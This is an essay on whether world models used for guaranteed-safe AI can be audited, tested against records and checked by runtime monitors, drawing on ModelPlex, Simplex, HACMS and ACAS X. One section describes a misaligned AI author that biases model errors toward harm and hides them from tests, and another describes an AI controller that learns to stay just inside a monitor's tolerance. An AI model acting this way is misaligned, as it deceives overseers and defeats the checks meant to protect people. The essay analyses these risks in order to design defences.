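In ARIA's second thesis, Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team of people audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents, especially the specifications and assumptions. The evidence so far on whether people can do this is discouraging.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of formal rules for a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether each set was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed the rules would win, and if not, whether some permitted plan could lose or no plan could obey the rules. On average they were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

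When the rules allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. This is close to the problem of omissions, because the reviewer had to notice that the rules failed to exclude something harmful. Participants had a complete description of the game, which nobody has for a river. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference.

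Part of the trouble is that formal words don't mean quite what they mean in English. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how people, including those trained in formal methods, misunderstand linear temporal logic, a standard language for stating what a system must do over time. Siu and colleagues cite "until" as a word people commonly misread. In this logic, "the gates stay open until the level is below 60" also requires the level to eventually fall below 60.

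Reviewers' approval is also weak evidence that a specification is right. In the user study in *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 people rated the clarity and accuracy of AI-written specifications about as highly as those of the reference versions, but nobody measured whether they would have noticed a mistake.

Careful experts can still find errors that machines miss. Wang and colleagues generated specifications for 3,037 programming problems. Each specification has one version that defines a correct answer and another that a computer can run on test cases. All passed the tests and a review by language models. Attempts to prove that the two versions agreed exposed errors in 31 problems. Experts then reviewed 300 problems by hand and found errors in 21. In nine of these, the two versions agreed, but both misstated the problem. A later attempt to prove the reference programs correct revealed one error that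 the experts had missed.

Proof and human review therefore catch different mistakes. But these were short puzzles with written instructions, so the experts could compare each specification with the instructions. An auditor looking for what is missing from a world model has no such instructions and can only compare the model with the world itself.

### Helping the auditor

Concrete cases are easier to judge than formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which a user looks at possible sequences of events and says which are acceptable. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. If each answer removed half of the candidates, 20 answers would be enough to pick one formula out of a million. A dam operator shown a day on which the level stays at 99 for 19 hours would probably object, although the specification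 allows it.

These sequences contain only what is in the model, so the operator won't see the footbridge in a list of water levels. Somebody also has to walk along the river and ask what else each release would do.

Comparing rival models can show an auditor where to look. Software can search for situations in which two models disagree and put the question to a hydrologist, who doesn't have to read either program. When *World-Time Compute* compared 30 programs this way, a program was wrong exactly when it disagreed with the majority. But the paper warns that the method fails when every program is based on the same misreading of an ambiguous rule, as happened with the nine agreeing pairs of Wang and colleagues. Agreement is also no evidence about a danger that every model omits, so the rival models should start from descriptions written by different people. Asking one language model to interpret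 the same text thirty times gives much less independence.

What an author sees before writing also matters. The method in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) has a language model use only the requirement to work out what a program should do, before it sees the program, so a bug in the program can't influence that first answer.

Auditors could also measure their own performance by planting omissions. Suppose someone secretly deletes 20 known dangers from a model, and the auditors find 12 of them along with 6 real omissions. If the real omissions are equally hard to spot, the auditors found about 60 percent of those too, which means there were about ten and about four remain. Four is probably too low, because people can only delete dangers they have thought of, and the real omissions are likely to be harder to spot. The estimate would still be more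 informative than an auditor's signature on the model.

### If the AI author is misaligned

The gatekeeper can check a proof without trusting the AI that found it. There is no comparable check for a world model, so it matters who wrote the model and what their aims were.

Suppose the river delivers 5 to 15 units an hour, but the model's range is 5 to 14. A planner that earns more when the level is high will leave no margin for the missing unit, so an inflow of 15 will flood the reservoir. A careless author might just as easily have written 16, which would only make the plan more cautious, whereas a misaligned author would always err in the harmful direction.

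The AI could also deliberately hide an error where the tests are unlikely to find it. The formula (1 − r)^N gives the chance that the tests miss a rule the AI got wrong by accident, but an AI that knows how the tests work can choose a rule that they will almost certainly miss. If the same AI then proposes the plans, it can make plans that exploit the false assumption. The accuracy of an AI's models on ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that the AI is honest.

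One AI system should write the world model and a different one should propose the plans, although systems with similar training may share the same faults or cooperate. People should choose test cases that the system writing the model has not seen, including extreme ones. Aguilar Martín built a small game to fool random tests. A false model of the game passed 2,000 random games, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner revealed the error. That test required the true rules for comparison.

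The modelling language can also make omissions less dangerous. In PDDL, a fact stays the same unless the author says otherwise. A safer language would let every variable take any value unless a line in the model restricts it. Forgetting a line would then make the model more cautious. Any assumption that could make a plan look safer than it is would have to be written as a restriction, such as "inflow is at most 14". Auditors could demand evidence for each restriction, which is easier than working out what a finished model has left out. Someone would still have to notice the footbridge, because a variable that isn't in the model has no restrictions to check.

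## Testing the model against the world and monitoring it in use

Evidence for a restriction such as "inflow is at most 15" has to come from the river. Engineers can collect some before they rely on a plan, by comparing the model with records, and more while the plan is in use, from a runtime monitor.

### Checking the model against records

In conformance testing, engineers record what the real system does and check whether the model allows it. For the reservoir they can do this every hour, because

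inflow = change in level + outflow.

If the level rose from 50 to 57 while the gates released 10 units, then 17 units flowed in. A model that allows inflows of 5 to 15 excludes this, so the engineers have to widen the range to at least 5 to 17 and verify every plan again. The three-release plan still works and keeps the level between 35 and 67. The guarantee for a constant outflow of 10 shrinks from 10 hours to 7.

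Modelers sometimes have to loosen an equation to make a model fit real behavior. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height it was dropped from. His model assumes that the ball leaves the ground as fast as it arrives, so every real ball departs from the model at its first bounce. The conclusion still holds for real balls, and the proof can be repaired by letting the ball leave at any speed up to its landing speed. Platzer adds that renaming the bouncing-ball model as a car model would not make any car safer.

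Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Safety in the model carries over to the real system only if the model can reach every state that the real system can reach, and records show only the states reached so far. Suppose engineers set the model's range to the lowest and highest hourly inflow in one year of records, and that inflows are independent and follow the same distribution every year. The highest inflow of two years is equally likely to fall in either year, and so is the lowest, so there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one of them falls in the second year and lies outside the model's range.

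### How much a clean record shows

The formula for the chance that tests miss a rare rule also applies to failures. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. If n trials produce no failures, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

Fifty years of hourly records give 438,000 trials. If the inflow never left the model's range in that time, the upper bound on how often it leaves is one hour in 146,000, or about one hour every 17 years. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

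In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies side by side. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini gave a rule of thumb in 1993 that, without other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has about even odds of running for another t hours without failing.

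Fixing faults and testing again doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They estimated that if the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Engineers who expand a world model after every surprise face a similar slowdown, because the remaining surprises are the rare ones.

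Testers can sometimes run software faster than it runs in use. If a controller makes one decision an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 32 years instead of a million. But nobody can speed up the river, and a simulated river tests the controller only against another model.

All these bounds also assume that later use resembles the tests. Suppose that over the fifty clean years the operators kept the level above 80 in only 1 percent of hours. Those 4,380 hours bound the failure rate at high levels at about 0.07 percent an hour. A planner that kept the level above 80 all year could therefore cause about six failures a year without contradicting the record.

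Even those 4,380 hours may be misleading. If the operators let the level rise only in dry weather, the record contains no storms at high levels, but a planner that keeps the level high in all weather will encounter them. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) draws on Judea Pearl's work on causation to distinguish predicting what is likely from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions, as a planner does.

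### Turning a proof into a runtime check

Monitoring a model at runtime is easier than testing it, because a monitor only has to determine whether the model fits the current run. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from the model that the safety proof covers.

Their running example is a water tank. A controller chooses the flow f into the tank, or out of it if f is negative, and at most T seconds pass before it chooses again. With x for the level and m for the maximum, the model requires

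−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T.

The tank can't overflow before the next decision, because at most m − x can flow in. The method then has four steps.

1. A theorem prover shows that every run of the model that starts at a safe level stays at safe levels.
2. The program writes down a question: does the model have any run that leads from one set of readings to the next? Nobody could answer this directly at runtime, because it involves differential equations and free choices.
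3. The prover simplifies the question and discards whatever is always true. Only arithmetic on the two sets of readings is left.
4. While the tank is in use, the monitor fills in each new pair of readings. If a pair fails, a fail-safe controller takes over.

For the tank, with a plus sign for the new readings and t for the time between them, the check is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T, x⁺ = x + f⁺t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

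If every pair so far has passed, the model allows each step and therefore the whole sequence. The proof from step 1 covers every sequence the model allows, so the present level is safe.

That conclusion alone adds little, since anyone could read the present level off the gauge, but the monitor can also give an early warning. It goes off when the tank departs from the model, which may be long before a monitor that watched only for an overflow would go off. Mitsch and Platzer add a second monitor that checks each command before it reaches the valves, and a third that predicts whether a command would keep the tank safe until the next check even if the water departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

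In their simulation, the controller requested too much inflow after 4 seconds, and the command monitor rejected the request. After 12 seconds, a small unexpected inflow began. The model monitor detected it at the next check, two seconds later, and the fail-safe controller kept the tank from overflowing. A monitor that checked only commands would have missed this inflow because the commands were fine.

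These checks can require little computation. For a water tank, a cruise control, a robot and a speed-limit system, the prover automatically derived command monitors with between 12 and 163 operations each. Monitoring the complete model was harder. For the speed-limit system, it took an older prover and a lot of manual work, and the resulting formula had nearly 20,000 operations. These figures don't measure how many accidents the monitors would prevent.

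Real gauges are also noisy, so a monitor that required exact equality would raise constant alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. In the reservoir, a gauge that is off by up to 2 units can make the calculated inflow wrong by up to 4. To avoid false alarms, a monitor for the range 5 to 15 has to accept anything from 1 to 19, so a real inflow of 23 can go undetected for an hour. The three-release plan can tolerate that, because the level would reach 75 at most. A steady inflow of 16 units an hour could pass every hourly check, but gauge errors don't add up over time, so comparing readings nine hours apart is certain to detect it.

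The formulas also assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this with a chain of proofs from the model down to machine code, and they evaluated the result on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings behave as modeled, which the monitors check.

This kind of monitor checks a controller's commands, not how the controller chose them, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody can interpret. Platzer describes work with Nathan Fulton in which a learning system acts inside a verified "sandbox" that restricts it to commands the proof covers. A follow-up steers the system back towards safety when it leaves the conditions the model describes well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex in a case study of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for automated cars.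 In its second thesis, ARIA envisages certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as one system, which would also cover the handover between them.

### Handing over in time

The handover is the central idea of Simplex, an older design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complicated, high-performing controller runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by. The simple controller has to take over while it can still recover. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall, is still undamaged, but braking at 8 metres per second squared it needs 56 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to detect when the system is nearing the edge of the recoverable states, which the car crosses well before a collision.

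Simplex monitors the controller for faults but assumes the model of the physical system is correct, whereas ModelPlex also checks the model. Ammann favours a variant called black-box Simplex, in which the verifier confirms before each action that the backup controller could still recover afterwards. The verifier therefore needs to check only a couple of steps ahead, however long the AI controller runs. The long-term guarantee has to come from the backup controller, which is simple enough to provide one.

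Now suppose the reservoir's inflow jumps to 30 when the level is 65. If a flow meter upstream reports this immediately, the monitor triggers full release. The level still rises by 10 units an hour, so 3.5 hours remain before the reservoir overflows.

| What the monitor has | Plan in use | Level when it notices | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flow meter upstream | Either | 65 | 3.5 hours |
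| An hourly level reading | Three releases | 75 | 2.5 hours |
| An hourly level reading | Constant outflow of 10 | 85 | 1.5 hours |

The three-release plan does better than the constant outflow because its gates are already fully open at 65. The fallback cannot hold the level against 30 units an hour in any of these cases, but it allows more time for the storm to pass or for people downstream to leave.

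Engineers can still get a guarantee if they know how severe floods can get. Suppose hydrologists can show that a flood never brings more than 30 units an hour, never lasts more than three hours, and is always followed by ordinary flow. The worst case for the three-release plan is a flood that starts at a level of 60, when the gates are releasing only 10. The level rises to 80, then 90, then exactly 100 before it falls.

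Mitsch and Platzer state that a fail-safe action comes with a guarantee only if someone can bound how far the world departs from the model. Monitoring therefore replaces the assumption that the inflow stays between 5 and 15 with a weaker one about how far it can stray outside that range. The weaker assumption is easier to defend, but it still needs evidence about rare events, for which records are sparsest.

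### What a monitor misses

By design, ModelPlex does not monitor variables that don't matter to the proof, such as the water's temperature. It also does not monitor anything missing from the model, such as the footbridge, so it would raise no alarm if the released water washed the bridge away.

The monitor can also miss a false assumption about the dam. If the river delivers 10 units an hour and 3 of them escape through a crack, the level behaves exactly as it would with an inflow of 7 and no crack. The model allows an inflow of 7, so the monitor raises no alarm. The level is still safe for now, because the proof covers every inflow from 5 to 15. But water widens cracks, and by the time the readings leave that range, the dam may be beyond repair. A model that allows a wider range of inflows makes this worse, because a larger leak can go undetected.

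Some harms happen in a single step. Under the plan that keeps the level between 90 and 100, one hour of excess inflow can flood the reservoir, and the alarm would come too late to prevent it. How useful a monitor is therefore depends on the margins in the plan. Other steps can't be undone even when the alarm comes early, such as an operator reading a manipulative message from an AI system.

A monitor may also have nothing safe to switch to. If the outflow valve jams shut, the first reading that is too high for the ordered outflow reveals the fault, but the fallback uses the same valve. An attacker who controls the gauge can hide the problem by sending readings that fit the model. An AI controller with access to the monitor's tolerance could learn to stay just within it.

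### Whether a guarantee should need a monitor

Commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds said that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had ...". On this view, advocates who plan for monitors are admitting that they don't have a guarantee.

Nobody in that discussion answered him directly. A commenter who works on the approach came closest, arguing that proofs about each component limit the remaining error to the gap between the world and the model and the gap between the world and the specification. The commenter conceded that "guaranteed-safe" is the wrong name if the approach is just one more imperfect layer of protection.

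A safety proof holds only if the world behaves as the model allows, so ModelPlex uses a monitor to check whether it does while the system is running. Similarly, a pilot who trusts the stall speed in the manual still has to watch the airspeed to know whether the aircraft is staying above it.

This answers the charge of pointlessness, but Hatfield-Dodds is right to object to papers that claim too much. He raised that objection in the talk in which he called formal verification overrated, where he also said that he values a portfolio of approaches. A monitor can confirm that the condition has held so far, but future safety depends on the prediction, the fallback and the bound on how far the world can stray from the model. A customer who hears the word "guarantee" is unlikely to think of any of these.

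### Proposals for validating world models

In 2026, several people proposed making such checks a routine part of approving AI systems. Zou, who works on safety assurance at the University of York, argues that a model built for prediction usually lacks information an assurance case needs, such as the model's operating assumptions, limits on its uncertainty and causal links. In fog, for example, an automated car has to notice that an assumption has failed and work out what this means for safe driving. Zou wants one kind of model for hazard analysis, simulation, testing and monitoring, because teams now often use separate models that may imply different levels of acceptable risk. A ModelPlex alarm alone shows that the readings don't match the model, but not which assumption failed, so causal links could help in choosing a fallback. Zou's June article announced these "structural causal world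 models" and left the details for later.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, from July, argues that whoever deploys a system should be legally responsible for first showing that the simulated environment is valid for the intended use. An error in that environment can spread to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. The duty would begin when a model of any type produces output that moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certification. Tying the duty to use is sensible, because the exact-inflow model, though harmless in a classroom, is dangerous in a control room. Nuclear regulators already ask for similar evidence about programs that simulate reactor accidents.

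The proposal also requires a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. Investigators would need this record after an accident, and engineers could use it for the next round of conformance testing. A much harder requirement is that the system behave safely in conditions that the learned environment omitted or misrepresented. Taken literally, this calls for a fallback that works however wrong the model is, which Mitsch and Platzer say is impossible. A regulator could instead ask for a stated limit on the model's error and a fallback that works within that limit.

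Stanford Law School does not specify how much evidence is enough, since the science of evaluating world models is still young. Without a set threshold, a company could offer a thousand hours without a failure as validation, even though by the 3/n rule that record is compatible with a failure about every two weeks.

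## Changing the world to fit the model

Besides adding monitors or widening the model, engineers can change the river itself. Suppose they build a weir upstream that spills everything above 15 units an hour into a side channel. Whether the model's upper limit of 15 holds then depends on the weir instead of the weather.

The weir does not protect against droughts, so the inflow may still fall below the model's lower limit of 5. The three-release plan can handle this, as it did when the farmer's second pump cut the inflow to zero.

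The side channel has a limit too. If it can carry 40 units an hour, the cap holds until the river exceeds 55. Someone still needs evidence about floods, but a hydrologist can defend a limit of 55 much more easily than a limit of 15. An inspector can also check the weir for cracks and driftwood. The model leaves out the people who live along the side channel, whom the spilled water may affect.

### When the thing is wrong and the model is right

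A scientist who finds a mismatch between a model and the thing it describes will usually correct the model. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that engineers often do the opposite, because their model specifies something that does not exist yet and has to be built to match it. Lee (2016), in the talk *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, says that an engineer who finds a mismatch concludes that "the realization is flawed".

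Suppose the reservoir's monitor calculates an inflow of 16. If there were no weir, this would show that the model is too narrow, but with the weir in place it shows that the weir is leaking and has to be mended.

Engineers have no set method for finding a design that will follow a given model. According to *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), they can check a bridge design, for example, if necessary by building the bridge and seeing whether it falls down, but choosing which designs to try takes ingenuity.

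In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* (Cartwright, 1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes the related claim that laws of nature hold only where an arrangement she calls a nomological machine produces them. Such a machine has parts with stable capacities, a fixed enough layout, and shielding from interference. The sun and a single planet form one, and the planet traces an ellipse as long as nothing else massive pulls on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers found that Neptune was pulling on it, so the shielding had failed. A few of these machines occur naturally, but people build most of them.

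Many philosophers would reply that Newton's laws hold everywhere and that a shielded arrangement only makes them easy to see. A safety engineer doesn't need to settle this, because on either view simple, reliable behaviour is rare outside such arrangements, and an auditor can inspect an arrangement's parts, layout and shield.

### How a chip keeps an on/off model true

The wires in a computer chip carry voltages that vary with heat, interference and small differences in manufacture. Programmers ignore this variation and treat each wire as 0 or 1. *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (Ecker, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) explains how chip designers make such a crude model dependable.

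A gate is a small circuit that computes something like "and" or "not". Designers require every gate to send a cleaner signal than it needs to receive. In one family of chips, gates send a 0 as at most 0.4 volts but accept anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. They send a 1 as at least 2.4 volts but accept anything from 2.0 volts up as a 1. The 0.4-volt difference in each case is the noise margin. Between 0.8 and 2.0 volts, a gate might read either value.

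Suppose each wire adds 0.1 volts of interference. A gate that is sent a 0 receives at most 0.5 volts, treats this as a 0, and sends at most 0.4 volts if its own output is 0. The error is therefore no larger after a thousand gates than after one. If gates passed on the voltage they received, a 0 sent at 0.4 volts would reach 0.9 volts on the fifth wire and become unreadable. When the reservoir's gates respond to the level, errors similarly fade instead of adding up.

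Designers treat time in much the same way. A gate's output passes through meaningless voltages while it switches, so the storage elements read their inputs only when a clock ticks. Everything must have settled by then, which requires

T_clk ≥ t_cq + t_comb + t_setup + t_uncertainty.

T_clk is the time between ticks. The terms on the right are the time a storage element takes to output its value, the time the gates take to compute the next value, the time that value must hold steady before the tick, and an allowance for uneven ticks. If these are 0.05, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.1 nanoseconds, they total 0.9, so a chip that ticks once a nanosecond meets the condition. At 1.2 billion ticks a second, only 0.83 nanoseconds are available, and a storage element may catch a signal halfway between 0 and 1. A separate condition keeps new values from arriving too early.

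These rules forbid many circuits that would work. Lee notes that circuits without a common clock can be faster and need less peak power, but after forty years of research they have only niche uses. Engineers prefer the clock because it makes circuits much easier to understand. Following the rules gives them chips that repeat the same logical operation billions of times a second for years without a mistake.

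The world can still stop fitting the model, as RowHammer attacks on memory chips show. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip rewrites every row several times a second. As manufacturers packed the rows closer together, heavy use of one row began to drain its neighbours before the next rewrite. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found this fault in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

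Manufacturers responded by changing the chips to rewrite threatened rows sooner. Researchers later got around some of these fixes, so keeping the model true takes continuing work. The model could instead be changed to let any bit in memory change at any moment. Lee considers such a model for bits flipped by stray particles and concludes that it would be useless, because hardly any program could be proved to do anything.

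### Drones that professional hackers could not take over

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to find out whether formally verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results. At the start, a "red team" of professional hackers spent six weeks with each vehicle and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The hackers could take control of a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

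Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language designed to rule out common memory errors. They proved three properties of the result:

- Attacks that exploit memory errors don't work against it.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Its motor controller eventually acts on every proper message that reaches it.

The red team got another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in by radio.

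This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the proofs, because the original quadcopter had no security and almost any protection would have helped. The next round is better evidence. The researchers added an ordinary, unverified Linux system to run a camera, and used the verified kernel seL4 to separate it from the critical software. The red team received full administrator control of the Linux system. They destroyed the camera software during a flight, but could not break out of the Linux system or interfere with the flying. They did no better against a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

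In Cartwright's terms, seL4 was the shield. The researchers had to model only the few ways hostile code could reach anything outside its compartment, not what it might do inside.

A hostile government could work on an attack for much longer than six weeks, and the rules excluded any attack that needed physical access. The proofs also depended on the hardware working correctly, so they would not have covered RowHammer. An enemy could still jam the radio, since the third property applies only to messages that arrive. Proving that the motors carry out every proper command also doesn't show that those commands will keep the helicopter from hitting a hill.

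The proofs also took more work than the code. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took two person-years to design and write, and proving them correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. They advise writing a program and its proof together, which is easier than verifying existing software. They also advise against verifying everything when a small verified part can restrict what the rest does.

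### Building up from the hardware

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed starting with hardware whose properties have been proved. A chip would run a program only after checking an accompanying proof that the program obeyed stated rules. Its case would detect any attempt to open it and erase the chip's secret keys. Machines that could do serious harm would act only on commands that had passed such a check. Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to controllable general AI.

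Each layer in this design guarantees what the layer above it assumes. For example, someone proving a program correct can assume that memory is reliable because the chip's designers have already proved it.

The lowest layer has only physics beneath it, and it has to withstand the physical attacks that HACMS left out. Anyone holding the chip can disturb it with heat, lasers or a faulty power supply. A proof that the chip resists tampering therefore needs a list of such attacks, and that list may be incomplete. Unlike people who model rivers, chip designers can replace a part they don't understand with a simpler one. I find the proposal plausible for a few narrow devices, such as the controller of a DNA synthesizer, but much less plausible as the only path. It can stop harm only when the harm has to pass through a machine fitted with such a chip.

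### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

ARIA's programme has moved towards systems that people can build to order. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) still presented electricity grids as the main example in June 2025. The programme was also funding researchers at AstraZeneca to model drug manufacturing and the company Lindus Health to improve clinical trial design.

By November his leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, he said in an interview with ARIA. It would protect the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme's second thesis, from May 2026, focuses first on cybersecurity and leaves energy, transport and medical devices until the tools have matured. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists cybersecurity as the funding track open to new applicants.

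Dalrymple's main reason was that AI had progressed faster than he expected, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical industries. The second thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It also cites AI's growing ability to attack computer systems. The £18 million once meant for machine learning now pays for the modelling and proof tools.

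ARIA's change of direction postpones the test of whether anyone can build a sound model of a grid, perhaps beyond the programme's end in 2027. The change is not evidence that nobody can, because ARIA did not say that modelling physical systems had failed, and it described its conviction in the original vision as "unchanged".

Ammann writes in the thesis that for models of the climate, epidemics or whole economies, verification may have to aim for the lower goal of consistency instead of correctness. Scientists could still use this to check whether the parts of a large model contradict each other. But a consistent model can be inaccurate, as the exact-inflow model of the reservoir is, since no river behaves the way it assumes.

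### What it costs to enclose a task

Trains are easier to prove safe than cars, partly because rails, signals and fences prevent most of the situations a car could face. However, trains can run only where there is track.

Removing from the world what a model leaves out can also do damage. From the late eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woods with even rows of a single species, which made the timber much easier to count and predict. According to a 1998 book by the political scientist James Scott, the first generation of trees grew well, but later ones often did badly. The foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that had kept the soil fertile.

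Some tasks are much easier to enclose than others.

| Task | What people can hold fixed | What still gets in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying a drone's software | Which programs and messages reach the controls | Jamming, faulty hardware |
| Making a drug | Ingredients, temperature, sterility | Contaminated supplies |
| Running a grid | Equipment and its operating limits | Weather, demand, attacks |
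| Treating a patient | The drug and the dose | Other illnesses, other drugs, habits |
| Economic policy | The policy itself | How people respond to it |
| Persuasion | The length and form of a message | What it means to the listener |

Grids are somewhere in the middle, and their operators already spend heavily to keep them predictable. They run spare power stations below capacity so that supply can follow sudden changes in demand. According to Dalrymple, Britain's National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing. He hopes AI with safety guarantees could reduce this waste. But some of the savings would come from thinner margins, which would allow a smaller error in the model to cause a blackout.

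A sterile tank in a drug factory is a good nomological machine, but a patient is not. In a clinical trial, doctors create one for a while by selecting the patients, fixing the dose and watching what happens. Afterwards, the drug goes to people who combine it with alcohol or several other medicines.

Social policies can fail in the same way when governments move them to a new place. *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them* (Pemberton and Cartwright, 2014) discusses a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave mothers money and taught them about nutrition. Malnutrition among their children fell markedly. The same approach failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law controlled the food budget and men did the shopping. A flawless proof that the programme works, based on a model of families in Tamil Nadu, could still have been useless in Bangladesh. Pemberton and Cartwright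 call laws of this kind "local and fragile".

An engineer who found a valve connected differently from the plan would reconnect it, but nobody should rearrange a Bangladeshi family to fit a plan. It is more sensible to change the programme, for instance by teaching the mothers-in-law. That means going back to the scientist's job of finding out how the world already works.

Persuasion is the hardest of these tasks to enclose, because its purpose is to change someone's mind. For a dam, it may be enough to restrict an AI adviser to a short list of approved flood warnings, but a teacher or doctor under the same restriction would be of little use. The other option is to make the listeners more predictable, but an AI system that did this would be manipulating them, which the guarantee was supposed to prevent.

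## Simplified models in aviation and nuclear safety

For decades, engineers have trusted lives to simplified models of airspace and of the first seconds after a reactor pipe bursts, though nobody can fully control either. The closest precedent for the AI proposals is an aviation system that computes its advice using a small probabilistic model of two aircraft.

### Advice worked out before take-off

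The US Congress required airliners to carry TCAS in response to mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, which killed 226 people in total. TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and assumes that pilots respond after five seconds. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, it told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew descended instead because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the two aircraft collided.

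*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, the intended replacement for the current system, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsors. The ACAS X model includes only two aircraft. Its state consists of the distance between them, their relative height, how fast each is moving, and what advice the pilot already has. Every second, each aircraft may change its rate of climb, with probabilities that depend on the advice. The model assigns a large penalty to a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It assigns a small penalty to an alert, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

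A computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. In an example with invented figures, a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. In one state, flying on has a 3 percent chance of leading to a near collision, so its expected penalty is 30. Climbing lowers the chance to 1 percent, so its expected penalty is 10, plus 10 for the alert. The table entry for that state is therefore "climb", and its total of 20 is used in the calculation for the states one second earlier. This method, called dynamic programming, takes account of every path through the model without listing them. In 2012 it took ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates once a second where both aircraft probably are and looks up the best advice in the table.

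The advice can only be as good as the model. In a simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues use as an illustration, pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The optimized table then gives no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, because alerts that late can't help in that model, although a real pilot might react in two seconds. The designers therefore gave the full model a range of response times.

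Aircraft often land side by side on parallel runways. The ACAS X model also left out these approaches, because they are rarely dangerous unless somebody makes a mistake. In simulations, ACAS X had a 47 percent lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40 percent fewer alerts overall, but it gave 38 percent more alerts on parallel approaches.

### Checking the table with a second model

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) checked the table against a separate model without probabilities. The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and so does the pilot's own aircraft, except that it can climb and descend. In the standard case, the pilot starts to comply with an advisory within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared) or more.

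Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot has to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. It reaches that rate in about three seconds. After that, if it has been responding for t seconds, it has gained

25t − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet.

The aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, or 10.6 seconds including the pilot's delay. If another aircraft is at the same height and the two are closing at 800 feet a second, the advice has to come while they are about 9,000 feet apart. The actual proof makes a more conservative assumption, that the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction during the delay.

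The team used this geometry to derive a "safe region" for each piece of advice, the positions from which the other aircraft can't come too close however the pilot follows it. They used a theorem prover to show that advice given only within its safe region never leads to a near collision in the model. Checking the advice for one state then takes a little arithmetic instead of a search through every possible future. A cluster of 480 processor cores checked the table's 648 billion states in about eight days.

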